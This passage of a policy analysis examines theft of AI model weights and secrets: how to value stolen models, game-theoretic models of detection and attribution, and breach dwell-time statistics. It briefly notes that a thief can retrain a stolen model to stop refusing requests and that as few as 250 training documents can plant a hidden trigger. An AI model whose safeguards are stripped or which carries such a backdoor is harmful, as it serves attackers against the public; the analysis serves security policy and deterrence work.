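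Even so, some published estimates look too high. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of advantage. That seems unlikely for the weights of a released model, since even a newcomer can download a model that is only a few months behind. The estimate may be more accurate if the thief also took the developer's unreleased models and its methods for building the next ones.

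### Dangerous capability acquired

An average score across many tests can hide the AI ability that matters most to a thief. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. In the testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Lohn gave several reasons why that was changing.

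The leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. XBOW, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, had topped a leaderboard for finding them, ahead of every human. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's new model Mythos, so theft was the only way for China to learn what it could do. AI companies also held a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which made them tempting targets even for thieves who did not want their models.

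Government tests support the part of his argument about hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. It found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

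So the lag in hacking is a little longer than the general lag, but the value of a month's lead varies. A thief who gained a one-month lead in April 2026 could have obtained a large jump in hacking ability, while the same lead during a period of slower progress might have brought little improvement.

A stolen model can also be more dangerous than its public version, because the thief can train it to stop refusing requests and lacks a company's legal and commercial reasons for caution.

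Free models limit how much a stolen model is worth. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Any government can do the same with a downloaded model. Stealing a better model adds only the capabilities that free models lack, and outsiders may be unable to measure those if the victim has never released the stolen model.

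### How an unreleased model changes the answer

Epoch's gap leaves out models that developers have not released. If a thief stole such a model three months before its release, the lead in the earlier example would grow by about three and a half points, from five to more than eight. If the lead started at the directly measured gap of eight points, it would grow to nearly twelve.

The difference would be far greater for a model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes a developer's research five times as fast. A thief who used it for three months could in principle do fifteen months of research, so the stolen copy would keep producing value after better models overtook it. His factor of five is invented, and a real thief would probably gain less. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026),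 and a faster researcher still has to wait for chips to run them.

### Computing power the thief needs

Weights are useless without chips to run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes a future in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while models use a hundred times more computing to answer each question. A thief serving the public on the scale of today's leading companies would then spend far more on running the model than it had saved on training. Banerjee argues that even today a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

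This measure is useful for discounting the others, but it is inaccurate for small, valuable uses. A hacking unit with a few hundred users needs only a tiny fraction of the chips that a public chatbot needs. A thief without chips can also pass the stolen technology to someone who has them.

### Secrets compared with weights

The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues has the most careful recent comparison of algorithmic secrets and model weights. They say that a stolen method gives the thief a "generative advantage" that can be applied to one model after another, and that this makes some secrets strategically more valuable than any single model. Their example is the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. Somebody who stole it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

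They decline to estimate what any particular theft would cost, but their figures allow a rough comparison. They report that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of computing by about three each year, and that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Together, these increase effective computing about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a threefold increase takes about five months. A thief who obtained a year of algorithmic progress that it otherwise lacked would therefore gain about five months, close to the lead from stealing a released model.

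One company's secrets are worth less than this because the factor of three describes the whole field from 2012 to 2023, including published methods. However, a method remains useful for later models after stolen weights have stopped being useful.

The thief also has to be able to use the method. Epoch AI notes that a company that learns a rival's method still needs perhaps three months to train a new model, during which the rival moves ahead. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing would need about two years of algorithmic progress that the rival lacked to catch up. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample, because its algorithms helped it come close to leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing.

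Rivals may discover an AI secret independently, which ends its exclusive value. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies followed within months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the period of exclusive value a secret's shelf life, and think it can range from weeks to years.

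### Where the line could lie

The yardsticks rank five possible thefts quite differently.

| Stolen item | Development cost saved | Lead gained | Dangerous capability | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a current frontier model | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | About 5–10 index points for a developer of open models; more if unreleased | High if the model is good at hacking | Modest for a small team, enormous for a public service |
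| Weights of an older model that a free one has matched | Almost none | None | Little beyond the free model | About the same, for little return |
| Training code | Part of the research bill | Nothing until the next training run | None until then | Enough to train a frontier model |
| One algorithmic secret | From almost nothing to a large share of each later run | Weeks to years | Usually indirect | Large for a training method, small for a way of refining a finished model |
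| List of undisclosed vulnerabilities | Little | None | Immediate, until users install the fixes | Almost none |

Training code is probably the hardest of the five to value. A complete system for training a model can be tens of thousands of lines long, and a thief has to adapt it to different chips and data. Lohn says that stolen designs are similarly not enough to build the machines that print advanced chips, and that the experience needed to keep those machines running is in their engineers' heads. He adds that companies are now writing this experience down so that AI systems can use it, which makes it easier to steal.

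Development cost can greatly understate what stolen technology is worth, as the vulnerability list shows. Suppose the list names 5,000 flaws and turning each into a working attack costs $1,000, the price Epoch found for the Firefox fixes. A thief would save at most $5 million on that work, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Yet the thief might be able to use the list to break into computers all over the world without needing a data centre. The list could stay useful for a long time, because many organisations install fixes slowly. Lohn says that Anthropic had not released its full list because the volume overwhelmed even Anthropic. A no-theft pledge would have to mention such lists explicitly, since a thief could claim that a list of flaws in other companies' software is not AI technology.

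If thefts were judged by what the victim originally spent, stealing GPT-5's weights in May 2026 would count as enormous and stealing the vulnerability list as trivial, which is surely the wrong way round. A more sensible rule would count a theft as significant if the thief gained something useful that it had the chips to exploit and could not download or develop itself within an agreed number of months. Most thefts of a newly released frontier model would qualify under a three-month threshold, but almost none would under a twelve-month one, on Epoch's figures. Vulnerability lists and models with exceptional hacking ability would need a separate test, because months of general progress are a poor measure of their value.

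### Why thief and victim rank the same theft differently

Lohn argues that the United States and China have different goals for AI. American companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost, because they hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace much of the workforce and improve itself. China wants its AI to be widely used, and its companies offer free models that are good enough for many jobs. Chan (2026) likewise told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. If so, an American company might regard the loss of its best model weights as a catastrophe, while a Chinese company might find those weights less valuable than a method that halves the cost of running an ordinary model.

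These priorities could change. Epoch's newsletter says China's latest Five-Year Plan shows signs of more interest in AGI, and a state that pursued AGI would value unreleased research models much more.

The thief may also distrust the model it has stolen. The Chinese government blocks American AI services and worries that foreign models carry their makers' views or hidden triggers. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant such a trigger. A developer could also plant one on purpose. Banerjee suggests a secret phrase that would let the developer recognise its model if the thief offered it to the public. A cautious thief might therefore study a stolen model in a closed laboratory and never deploy it. This would make the model worth less to the thief but would not reassure the victim.

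In other cases the victim loses more than the thief gains. Lohn thinks theft would serve China both by strengthening Chinese industry and by weakening American companies' markets and influence. A thief that gave a stolen model away would earn nothing directly, but the victim could lose customers everywhere. A definition of significance that counted only the thief's gain would leave out the victim's losses.

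### What a published threshold would tell a thief

If officials publish a threshold, thieves will know roughly what they can take without a serious response. With a six-month threshold, the obvious target is a model worth five months of lead. Thieves could also take code instead of weights, or split one large theft into several small ones.

The uncertainty of the estimates would help a thief that was caught. Estimates of the lag of open models in 2026 ranged from about three months to nearly eight, depending on the method, so the accused could choose the figure that put its theft below the threshold. A threshold in dollars would also go out of date. If it were $100 million in replacement cost, a model that had cost $400 million would fall below it after about a year.

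Keeping the threshold secret would avoid some of this, but the accused could then claim that the victim had set it after the theft. Companies also would not know which losses their government most wanted to hear about. A government would probably do better to publish the kinds of theft that count, such as theft of unreleased weights or vulnerability lists, without giving a number, and to reserve the right to respond to smaller thefts. People could still dispute borderline cases, but a thief would have no exact figure to stay under.

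## Mathematical models of how likely detection must be

A government considering stealing an AI model has to weigh what it would gain against what it might lose from a response. Mathematicians have studied decisions like this since the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned work on how to inspect a nuclear test ban. Their models can be used to calculate the detection rate a pledge would need, but the value of stolen weights and how often victims notice a theft have to be estimated from other evidence. For some values, no detection rate is high enough.

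### From gain and loss to a detection rate

Let G be the thief's gain from a theft and L its loss if the victim's country responds, both in the same units. Let q be the probability that a theft brings a response. Then q is the product of the chance that the victim detects the theft, the chance that the victim's government then identifies the state responsible, and the chance that the government then responds.

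Suppose the thief keeps what it stole whatever happens. It gains G for certain and loses L with probability q, so its average net gain is G − qL. The threat of a response deters it only if this is negative, so q must be greater than G/L.

Suppose that a timely response also takes away the gain. The thief gets G only if nobody responds in time, so its average result is (1 − q)G − qL. This is negative when q exceeds G/(G + L), which is an easier condition to meet.

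The following numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them. Suppose the thief would lose five times as much from a response as it gained from the theft, and that attribution and response are each 50 per cent likely. Both happen a quarter of the time, so q is a quarter of the detection rate. If the thief keeps the model, deterring theft requires q to exceed 1/5 and the detection rate to exceed 80 per cent. If the response removes the gain, q must exceed 1/6 and the detection rate must exceed about 67 per cent.

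If the loss is only three times the gain, q must exceed 1/3 to deter a thief that keeps the stolen model. In this case q can't exceed 1/4 even if the victim detects every theft, so no detection rate is high enough to deter the thief.

| Thief's loss from a response | Detection needed if the thief keeps the model | Detection needed if the response removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times its gain | No rate is enough | No rate is enough (at 100%, stealing and abstaining are equally good) |
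| 5 times | More than 80% | More than 67% |
| 10 times | More than 40% | More than 36% |
| 20 times | More than 20% | More than 19% |

In this calculation, better attribution helps as much as better detection. If the chance of attribution were 80 per cent instead of 50, the 80 per cent chance of detection required in the table would fall to 50 per cent.

The two columns converge as the penalty grows because removing the gain lowers the necessary penalty by the same amount, G, however likely the response is. The penalty has to exceed G/q if the thief keeps the model, and G/q minus G if it doesn't. In the earlier example of a response to one theft in eight, the penalty would have to exceed seven times the gain instead of eight. Denying the benefit, the hardest part of Nitze's definition to satisfy for AI, therefore adds little to deterrence when responses are rare, but much more when they are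 likely. If q were 80 per cent, the necessary penalty would fall from 1.25 times the gain to a quarter of it.

Taking the gain away never deters by itself, though. If L is zero, G/(G + L) equals one, and no probability is greater than one. This is Iklé's objection to merely restoring the earlier balance. The algebra also supports Dewey, who denied that the mere possibility of detection deters cheating. If a theft has a 1 per cent chance of bringing a response, the loss must be about a hundred times the gain to deter it.

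A victim can only guess at G, because the thief may value a stolen model quite differently from the victim. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) studied a similar problem in arms treaties, where one side does not know how the other values the possible outcomes. He mentions an approach that maximises "excess deterrence", which is similar to a safety margin. The margin for AI might have to be large. Suppose the victim estimates the thief's gain at $100 million, arranges a penalty of $500 million and achieves 85 per cent detection, which is enough according to the table. If the thief actually values the model at $150 million, q has to exceed 30 per cent. With attribution and response at 50 per cent each, even perfect detection would raise q only to 25 per cent, which would not deter the thief.

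### Why inspections leave some cheating

So far the detection rate has been a fixed number, but it depends on how hard the victim chooses to look. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the standard way to model that choice, called an inspection game. An inspector checks whether another party is meeting a legal obligation that it may have an interest in violating, and each side plans around what the other is likely to do.

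Here is a simple version with invented figures. Each month a company decides whether to search its network thoroughly, and a foreign government decides whether to steal. A search costs $1 million and always finds any theft. Finding a theft saves the company $20 million. If the company finds the theft, the government forfeits its gain and also suffers a loss five times as large.

If the company searched every month, the thief would never steal and the searches would be a waste of money. If the company stopped searching, the thief would steal every month and the company would want to start searching again. So in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, both choose at random.

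The company searches one month in six, because at that rate the thief does equally well whether or not he steals. The thief steals 5 per cent of the time, because at that rate a search costing $1 million saves $1 million on average. Some theft remains because without it the company would have no reason to pay for searches.

In this game, a harsher penalty reduces how often the company needs to search but not how often the thief steals. If the thief's loss rose from five times its gain to eleven, the company would need to search only one month in twelve, but the thief would still steal 5 per cent of the time. The rate of theft depends on what searching costs the company, so halving that cost would halve the rate. A real company's monitoring software runs all day at little extra cost, so the game better fits the decision whether to have expensive staff investigate a doubtful alert.

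Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asked what keeps an arms agreement going when detection is unreliable and no outside authority enforces it. He found that the better the verification technology is, the less often states will use it. If the invented company's searches found only half of all thefts, it would have to search one month in three, and the thief would steal 10 per cent of the time. Perfect searches would halve both figures. The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of how well a state verifies a pledge, since a fall may mean that the inspectors have better equipment.

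Inspectors often have fewer inspections than there are periods in which someone could cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out how best to use the inspections when the other side can count them and the inspector finds a violation only by inspecting while it happens.

In the smallest case, there is one inspection, two months and a penalty equal to the gain. Under his formulas, the inspector visits in the first month with probability one third, and the thief steals in that month with the same probability. If the thief waits and the inspector has already used the visit, the thief steals safely in the second month. Overall, the thief steals in five cases out of nine, and the inspector catches it in one of those five.

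Much of the thief's advantage comes from seeing the inspection. If the inspector kept the visit secret and picked the month by coin toss, the thief would be equally likely to win or lose the same amount, and would gain nothing on average. This favours a developer guarding its own network, because it doesn't have to announce its searches. Old network records may also let the developer find a theft months later, which von Stengel's inspector cannot do.

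Von Stengel also models a thief who can commit several violations for different rewards, for example by stealing nuclear material in batches, the last of which completes a bomb. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which is convenient because the inspector usually won't know. But this result relies on the penalty for each violation being proportional to its reward, and a government that doesn't know which file completed the thief's collection can hardly set penalties that way.

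If the inspector can instead commit in advance to the same random schedule, von Stengel finds that it gets full compliance for as long as it has inspections left. In the company's case, a firm promise to search slightly more than one month in six would mean that theft carried an expected loss every month. The promise would be hard to keep after several years of finding nothing, when each search would seem a waste of money.

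A prediction of regular cheating also fits experience badly. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. This could be because inspectors do manage to commit themselves, or because most states have reasons to comply that the payoffs leave out.

### When better attribution makes deterrence worse

A theft is harder to deal with when several states could have carried it out than when only one could. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several potential attackers, at most one of which has the opportunity to attack at a time. The defender sees a signal that something may have happened, works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty and decides whether to retaliate. It gains from punishing the right attacker and loses from punishing the wrong one.

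The defender can miss an attack, see one that never took place, or blame the wrong party. The possibility of punishing an innocent state changes the deterrence condition, because a state is deterred only by how much attacking would raise its risk of retaliation. If the loss from punishment is five times the gain from theft, and the thief keeps what it took, deterrence requires a more than 20 per cent chance of punishment when innocent states are never punished. If an innocent state already faces a 10 per cent chance of punishment, the thief must face more than 30 per cent.

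Baliga and colleagues' main finding is that attackers unintentionally encourage one another. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at lower risk. Their example is the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to direct suspicion at North Korea, which had a record of such attacks. Under a no-theft pledge between the United States and China, other thieves could still rely on China's reputation to divert suspicion from themselves, and China could still blame them for its own thefts.

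Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence always gets stronger when the defender reduces false alarms, or detects more attacks without getting worse at telling who carried them out. Other improvements in attribution can weaken deterrence.

In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look just like Saudi attacks. Evidence that used to point clearly to Saudi Arabia now makes the two countries equally likely culprits, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks more often. The extra Saudi attacks make Iran less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli. In the end Iran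 retaliates against nobody and both countries attack whenever they can.

A developer could make the same mistake by installing alarms that reveal a theft but don't identify the thief. The developer would still want the alarms to help close the breach. Their effect on a pledge is less certain, because many unattributed thefts make every suspect harder to accuse.

Even evidence that is better in every respect can weaken deterrence. In an example with a single attacker, the gain from attacking is a third of the loss from retaliation. The defender receives a warning after 75 per cent of attacks, but also 25 per cent of the time when there was no attack, and is willing to retaliate if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The attacker attacks a quarter of the time. The defender then discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. The absence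 of the snippet is now some evidence of innocence, so the defender is more reluctant to act on warnings without it, and the attacker attacks a third of the time.

In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill reaches the related conclusion that a good treaty verification system can leave its users less certain than a poor one, even while it deters more violations and raises fewer false alarms. Suspicious evidence from a reliable system deserves more trust because of its source, but also more doubt because the other side would probably not dare to cheat against such a system. American officials may therefore have been wrong to ask for unambiguous evidence of Soviet behaviour.

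Baliga and colleagues also find that every attacker attacks less if the defender can commit to a retaliation policy beforehand. Under the best such policy, the defender may retaliate less than it would without commitment when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In a shorter policy piece, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. They also suggest concentrating on the attackers that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most active.

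In their model, giving the defender a harsher option always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use the mild response instead of a severe one. By this reasoning, a private protest is a risky addition to a government's possible responses to AI theft, although it may be the only one that fits weak evidence.

### When the victim prefers to say nothing

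Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knows the culprit always gets some benefit from retaliating. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, drop that assumption. In their "blame game", an attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not, and the victim may or may not know which. If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, the attacker loses and the victim gains. If the victim blames an invulnerable one, it only hurts itself, for instance by looking weak or inviting retaliation.

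A vulnerable attacker facing a hesitant victim holds back if it thinks the chance that the victim knows enough to blame it is greater than its gain from attacking divided by its loss from being blamed. This is the same condition, q > G/L, derived from a different starting point. An invulnerable attacker loses nothing from being blamed, so it always attacks, however likely detection or attribution is.

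Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own ability to attribute attacks. It does better by reducing the attacker's gains or making blame more damaging to the attacker. That looks too pessimistic as a general rule, since they also find that peace between two vulnerable states could be more stable if both improved their attribution. But it is a fair warning against spending heavily on forensics without a usable response to the attacks they identify.

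Silence also harms the victim, for example by provoking public anger at a government that does nothing. A victim that knows it can't hurt the attacker will speak up only if silence would harm it more than speaking up would. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, and why Japan did not accuse China when China cut off exports of rare earths, even though both victims could tell who was responsible.

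A victim that is unsure whether an accusation will hurt the accused should make one only if success is likely enough to justify the risk. Suppose, to use invented values, that the victim gains 2 from a successful accusation, loses 4 from a failed one and loses 1 by staying silent. It should then accuse only if it is more than 50 per cent sure of success. If public anger at home raised the loss from silence to 3, that threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. Such anger can therefore push a government into accusations it would otherwise have thought too risky, even without new evidence.

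The United States cannot easily retaliate in kind against commercial espionage. Edwards and colleagues point out that American companies hold secrets that China or North Korea would want, while the reverse is not always true. The American government also calls economic espionage illegitimate, so practising it would undermine its own position. A no-theft pledge might make blame slightly more damaging, since the accused country would have broken its word as well as stolen from a company. The size of this effect depends on whether others believe the accusation.

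Tracing an attack to a country is often easy, but showing that its government was behind it is much harder, according to the University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* Edwards and colleagues describe one way around this, which is to hold a government accountable for attacks that others launch from its territory. In 2008 Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would do this if another group there fired rockets. In their model, such a threat is credible if the government is vulnerable and able to restrain the group. A pledge that obliged states to stop thefts launched from their territory would work the same way, so attribution would only require finding the right country.

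### Monitoring that exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states often don't agree to more monitoring even when cheating is hard to detect. In their model, one state might secretly arm, and another offers it concessions in return for restraint. The first state can stay closed, so that the other has to rely on spies and satellites, or it can allow monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also reveal information that would help the other state in a war.

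Leaving out a discount for future benefits, a deal can prevent secret arming if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the total value the deal saves the two states, W is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the largest reward the cheater could forfeit, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

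Suppose, again with invented numbers, that λ is 20 per cent, S is 10, W is 40 and k is 2. Monitoring then has to catch at least 50 per cent of attempts. If success were worth 50, monitoring would have to catch at least 75 per cent.

The conditions for AI are less favourable than the formula suggests. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns immediately when a state has succeeded in arming, which is why λ appears on the left side as a way for cheating to be revealed. But a successful theft of model weights may stay hidden. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm.

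Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. A deal may be impossible when monitoring also makes the inspected state more vulnerable militarily. Suppose the deal requires a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but inspections that achieve more than 50 per cent would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Then no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

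Coe and Vaynman support their theory with cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in the 1990s, after it had given up its programmes, because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. They say that warships should be easier to limit than similarly powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't resemble anything civilian. Model weights are more like cyber weapons in these respects.

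In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to a possible agreement to declare large AI training runs. An inspector could use records of chip use to learn how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. Better analysis would detect more violations but also extract more secrets from the same records, so the inspected state might hand over less. A technically stronger monitor could therefore leave less room for agreement. Daley wants systems that separate the answer about compliance from other information and let the inspected party check what was collected, but he says that whether they can work against a determined state is conjecture.

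A no-theft pledge avoids part of this trade-off, because the victim can monitor its own network without learning anything about the thief's computers. But the trade-off returns when the victim has to convince others that a theft occurred. The company might have to show how it stores its weights, and its government might have to reveal a spy or an intercepted message. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar "disclosure dilemma", in which publishing evidence of one violation can make the next one harder to detect. A government can protect its sources by keeping quiet, but then the thief is less likely to face a response, however good the detection was.

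### What the formulas leave out

Deterrence depends on what the thief believes q to be. Edwards and colleagues note that countries have an incentive to overstate their skill at attribution, so a sensible thief will discount such claims. Excellent detection that the victim keeps secret won't deter a thief until the thief finds out about it. Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is, though they expect similar effects if attackers know it only roughly.

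These models also treat a state as a single decision-maker that adds up all its gains and losses. But an intelligence service may get the credit for a stolen model, while the sanctions fall on exporters who knew nothing about the operation. Suppose a response would do the country five times as much harm as the theft did it good, but the agency that decides feels the whole gain and only a fifth of the harm. The agency's gain and loss are then equal, so if it keeps the model, it would be no better off abstaining even if a response were certain. An agency that promotes officers for what they steal will be even harder to deter. The pledge might help if it gives a national leader a reason to overrule the agency, but the inequality doesn't account for a change in who decides.

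Most bureaucracies also don't calculate expected gains. An agency may keep stealing because last year's budget paid for the staff to do it, or stop because a minister wants to avoid a dispute at a summit. Deterrence can therefore be easier or harder than the formulas imply, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

Finally, the basic inequality treats the size of a response and its likelihood as independent, but a response that hurts the thief often hurts the victim too. Under broad trade sanctions, for example, American companies would lose customers and suppliers. If officials doubled the planned penalty from five times the thief's gain to ten, but the harm at home cut the chance of their using it from 50 per cent to 20, the average penalty after a proven theft would fall from 2.5 times the gain to twice the gain. If attribution stayed at 50 per cent and the thief kept the model, even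 perfect detection would no longer deter the theft, whereas any detection rate above 80 per cent would have been enough before.

This is consistent with Baliga and colleagues' finding that a harsher option always helps, because they assume that the defender keeps its old weapon alongside the new one. A government that replaces a moderate penalty with a severe one may be left with no response it is willing to use.

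## Breach statistics on how often and how soon theft is noticed

The deterrence calculations require a detection rate, but nobody can measure one for stolen AI models because there are no confirmed thefts of model weights. The nearest substitute is the record of breaches at companies and public bodies of all kinds. Investigators can often work out when an intruder got in and when the victim found out, and they call the time between the two the dwell time.

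### What Mandiant's investigators found in 2025

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that its staff spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time, from break-in to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

The median time to detection was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so resemble the insiders an AI developer has to worry about. Both groups want to stay unnoticed, whereas a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands money, has to reveal itself to get paid. For a state stealing a model, 122 days is a better starting estimate than the 14-day median, which combines spies with criminals who act quickly.

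Mandiant also records how victims first learned that something was wrong.

| How the victim first learned | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

A state that copies model weights won't announce it, so cases in which the attacker contacted the victim are of little use here. Excluding those cases, victims in 2025 discovered about 60 per cent of breaches themselves and learned of about 40 per cent from outsiders. These figures cover all kinds of attack, and the split may differ for espionage.

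Mandiant sells investigations, and its parent sells security software, so both benefit if readers worry about hidden intruders. The figures don't look especially alarmist, since they show victims getting better at finding intruders on their own. A more serious problem is that the sample includes only Mandiant's own cases. It leaves out companies that handled a break-in with their own staff and companies that never noticed one.

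### A regulator's count

Organisations must report serious breaches involving personal information to Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which does not sell security services. According to the OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024*, organisations became aware of 66 per cent of breaches less than 30 days after the incident. There were 594 notifications in that half-year, according to MLex's *Malicious attacks caused 308 data breaches in Australia in first-half 2025* (2025). Of the 539 breaches in an older edition of the OAIC report, 16 took more than a year to identify, according to iTnews' *OAIC finds 'multiple' Australian companies downplaying data breaches*.

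These figures are broadly consistent with Mandiant's overall median, but they probably make detection look faster than it would be for espionage. Only 308 of the 532 breaches in the first half of 2025 were malicious or criminal attacks. Many of the others were probably mistakes, and an employee who sends a file to the wrong person may notice the same day. The regulator's figures also cover only breaches of personal information, so a company that lost its model weights but no customer records might not have to report anything.

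The OAIC has an "unknown" category for cases in which the organisation couldn't establish when the breach happened. Cases in which the intruder erased the records would tend to fall into this category, so it may include some of the longest dwell times.

### Intruders who stayed for more than a year

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the American agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes an espionage case in which the hackers, in the agencies' assessment, worked for the Chinese state. On 11 April 2024 they entered an organisation's web server through a hidden program already on it, and the same day they copied a database of user accounts. They still had access on 3 September 2025, 510 days later. The agencies could not tell how the hackers first reached the server or when they planted the program, so the intrusion may have begun earlier.

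BRICKSTORM is the software the hackers used to keep their access, and SecurityWeek lists software and technology companies among the targets. The dwell time in Mandiant's own BRICKSTORM cases averaged 393 days. A few very long intrusions can pull a mean upwards, so part of the gap between this figure and the espionage median of 122 days comes from comparing a mean with a median.

The theft from F5, an American company whose products manage internet traffic, is closer to what an AI developer would fear. The intruders took some of the source code of its BIG-IP product and information about undisclosed flaws in it, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). An AI company's nearest equivalents would be its training code and a list of vulnerabilities. F5 discovered the intruders on 9 August 2025. Nextgov's *China is using advanced ‘Brickstorm’ malware against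 government and IT orgs* (2025) says they had reportedly been inside since 2023, which would mean they went unnoticed for at least 19 months.

F5 publicly disclosed the theft on 15 October 2025, 67 days after learning of it, and said it had waited at the request of the US Department of Justice. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) appeared the same day. Estimating detection times from public announcements therefore makes victims look slower to notice theft than they are. A thief who watches only the news will make the same mistake and may think the theft is undetected when the victim already knows.

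### Thefts that never enter the statistics

All these dwell times come from breaches that somebody eventually found. They are a poor guide to how soon a theft will be noticed because they leave out thefts that nobody noticed. RAND (2024) made this point in a study of how to protect model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. It said that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before discovery, and that many national security experts reported that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analysis based only on detected operations would therefore understate how common and how feasible such attacks are.

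The correction is simple to write down:

P(noticed within time t) = P(ever noticed) × F(t),

where F(t) is the share of noticed thefts that come to light by time t. Breach statistics give an estimate of F(t) but tell us almost nothing about P(ever noticed).

Suppose that victims or others eventually notice 60 per cent of thefts, and notice half of those within two weeks. The chance of noticing a theft within two weeks is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. The 50 per cent is roughly what Mandiant found for all attacks, but the 60 per cent is invented. Mandiant's median for espionage was four months, so it would take that long to reach the same 30 per cent. If only 20 per cent of thefts were ever noticed, the chance of noticing one within four months would be 10 per cent.

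Whether the 60 per cent or the 30 per cent figure applies depends on what the victim's government wants to do. If it wants to punish the thief, the 60 per cent figure applies, because even a late discovery can still lead to sanctions. That rate would be enough to deter a thief facing the tenfold penalty in the earlier calculations. To deny the thief the benefit, the government has to discover the theft in time, so the 30 per cent figure applies, and it would be too low in the same calculations.

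The selection problem also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose companies discover 60 of 100 thefts, 30 of them within two weeks. They then search their old records and find 20 more, each over a year old. Detection has improved from 60 thefts to 80, but the median dwell time has risen because only 30 of the 80 were discovered within two weeks. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to long espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. That could mean spies are hiding better, or investigators are catching more of the ones who always hid well.

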